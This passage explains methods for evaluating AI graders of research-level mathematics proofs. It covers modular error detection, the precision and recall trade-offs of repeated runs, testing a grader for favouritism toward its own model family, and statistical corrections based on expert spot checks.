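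The grader can also receive another model's analysis. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), graders mark the written proof and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed. Some see only the submission, while others also see AI-written reviews and a warning that these may be wrong. Their grades are compared with human grades. An incorrect review could still mislead the grader, just as the preliminary AI reviews might have influenced the students in the physics audit.

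An automated error detector has the narrower job of finding the step where a proof fails. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A final step determines which reported errors matter. In one olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The module check caught the mistake because the two statements clearly differ when placed side by side.

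Barkallah and colleagues measured their detector's recall, the share of known errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real. They tested it on 200 competition proofs, 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors, and 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch in which referees had marked 24 errors. At every level of precision, the detector had higher recall than a model that read the whole proof at once. The improvement was larger on the papers than on the competition proofs, where both methods could find about 90% of the errors if they ran several times.

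The First Proof part of the test is the most relevant to research-level grading, but it contains only 24 errors. If a detector found half of them, the standard error of its recall would be about ten percentage points. Abouzaid co-wrote the study and is an organiser of First Proof, although the referees marked the errors for a different purpose.

Running a detector several times finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a single run catches a given error half the time and wrongly flags 10% of sound proofs. If the runs are independent and a single flag is enough to reject a proof, eight runs catch the error 99.6% of the time but also reject 57% of sound proofs. That could still help a referee who wants a list of places to look, but it would be a poor way to grade proofs automatically.

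A detector that checks only the logic would also miss some of the worst faults in First Proof. GPT-5.5 Pro's argument would be valid if Guth's supposed theorem existed, so the detector would have to find and read the cited paper to catch the mistake.

### Whether a grader favours its own family

A grader can change a ranking if it is more lenient towards one system than another. Suppose Systems A and B each solve half of the tasks, and a grader accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. It rejects 90% of B's wrong answers but only 70% of A's, perhaps because A and the grader come from the same developer and make the same mistakes. A's measured pass rate is then 60% and B's is 50%.

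*OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses several model evaluators to judge answers to 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solve rate under every evaluator, so its first place doesn't depend on which one is used, but the evaluators could still share errors. The paper warns that agreement between them doesn't show how many wrong answers they accept. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

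A harness can create a similar bias even when the grader and the model writing the answers come from different families. ProofCouncil's third-batch entry used Claude and Gemini models alongside OpenAI's. If a harness has one of these models criticise each draft until it finds no more faults, the remaining errors will mostly be ones it can't detect. Using the same model as the grader would then inflate the harness's score. First Proof avoided this by using human referees.

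Testing a grader for favouritism requires experts to grade a sample of the same answers without knowing which system wrote them. If the grader accepts more of system A's wrong answers than of system B's, it favours A. Comparing a grader from OpenAI with one from Anthropic can show that they disagree, but not which is right.

### Choosing which answers experts check

An evaluator with limited expert hours should use them to measure how far the cheaper grader can be trusted. In the simplest case, experts check a random sample of the grader's decisions and find no errors. If they check 60, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 5%, because the chance of finding no errors at a 5% error rate would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%.

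That limit applies only to the answers the sample represents. If the 60 checks are spread evenly over five systems, each system has only 12. Twelve checks that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%, so the grader could be reliable overall and still grade one system's answers badly.

If the checks do find errors, the evaluator can correct the score. Let t be the share of answers that are really correct, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The pass rate q combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it lets through:

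q = ts + (1 − t)(1 − c)

Solving for t gives

t = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose the grader accepts 60% of a system's answers overall, and that it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The true share of correct answers is then (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 57%.

The correction has to use the grader's error rates on the same system's answers. If System B also has a pass rate of 60%, but the grader rejects 95% of its wrong answers, B's true rate is 0.55/0.85, or about 65%. An evaluator who measured the grader only on A's answers would correct both scores to 57% and call the systems equal. The correction is also sensitive to mistakes in these rates. If the grader really rejects 70% of A's wrong answers instead of 80%, A's true rate is 50%.

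An easier method is to sample the accepted and rejected answers separately. In A's case, experts would find that about 86% of the accepted answers and 14% of the rejected ones are correct. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all answers gives 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, which is again 57%. Checking only the accepted answers would miss the correct answers that were rejected.

If experts checked 60 accepted and 40 rejected answers for each of five systems, with two referees per answer, the referees would write 1,000 reports instead of 10,000. The standard error of A's corrected score would be about 3.5 points, compared with 5 points if the experts checked 100 random answers and the evaluators ignored the grader. Using the grader therefore improves precision about as much as having experts check another 100 random answers. But two systems' scores would still need to differ by roughly ten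 points to distinguish the difference from chance, so ranking systems with closer scores would require more checks.

Expert checks can also focus on the answers most likely to reveal a problem. *OpenProblemBench* proposes that experts review samples of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The samples come from several groups, including answers that every evaluator accepted, answers they disagreed about and answers they all rejected. Disagreements deserve more checks, but any estimate of the grader's error rate then has to weight each group by its real size, or the estimate will be too high.
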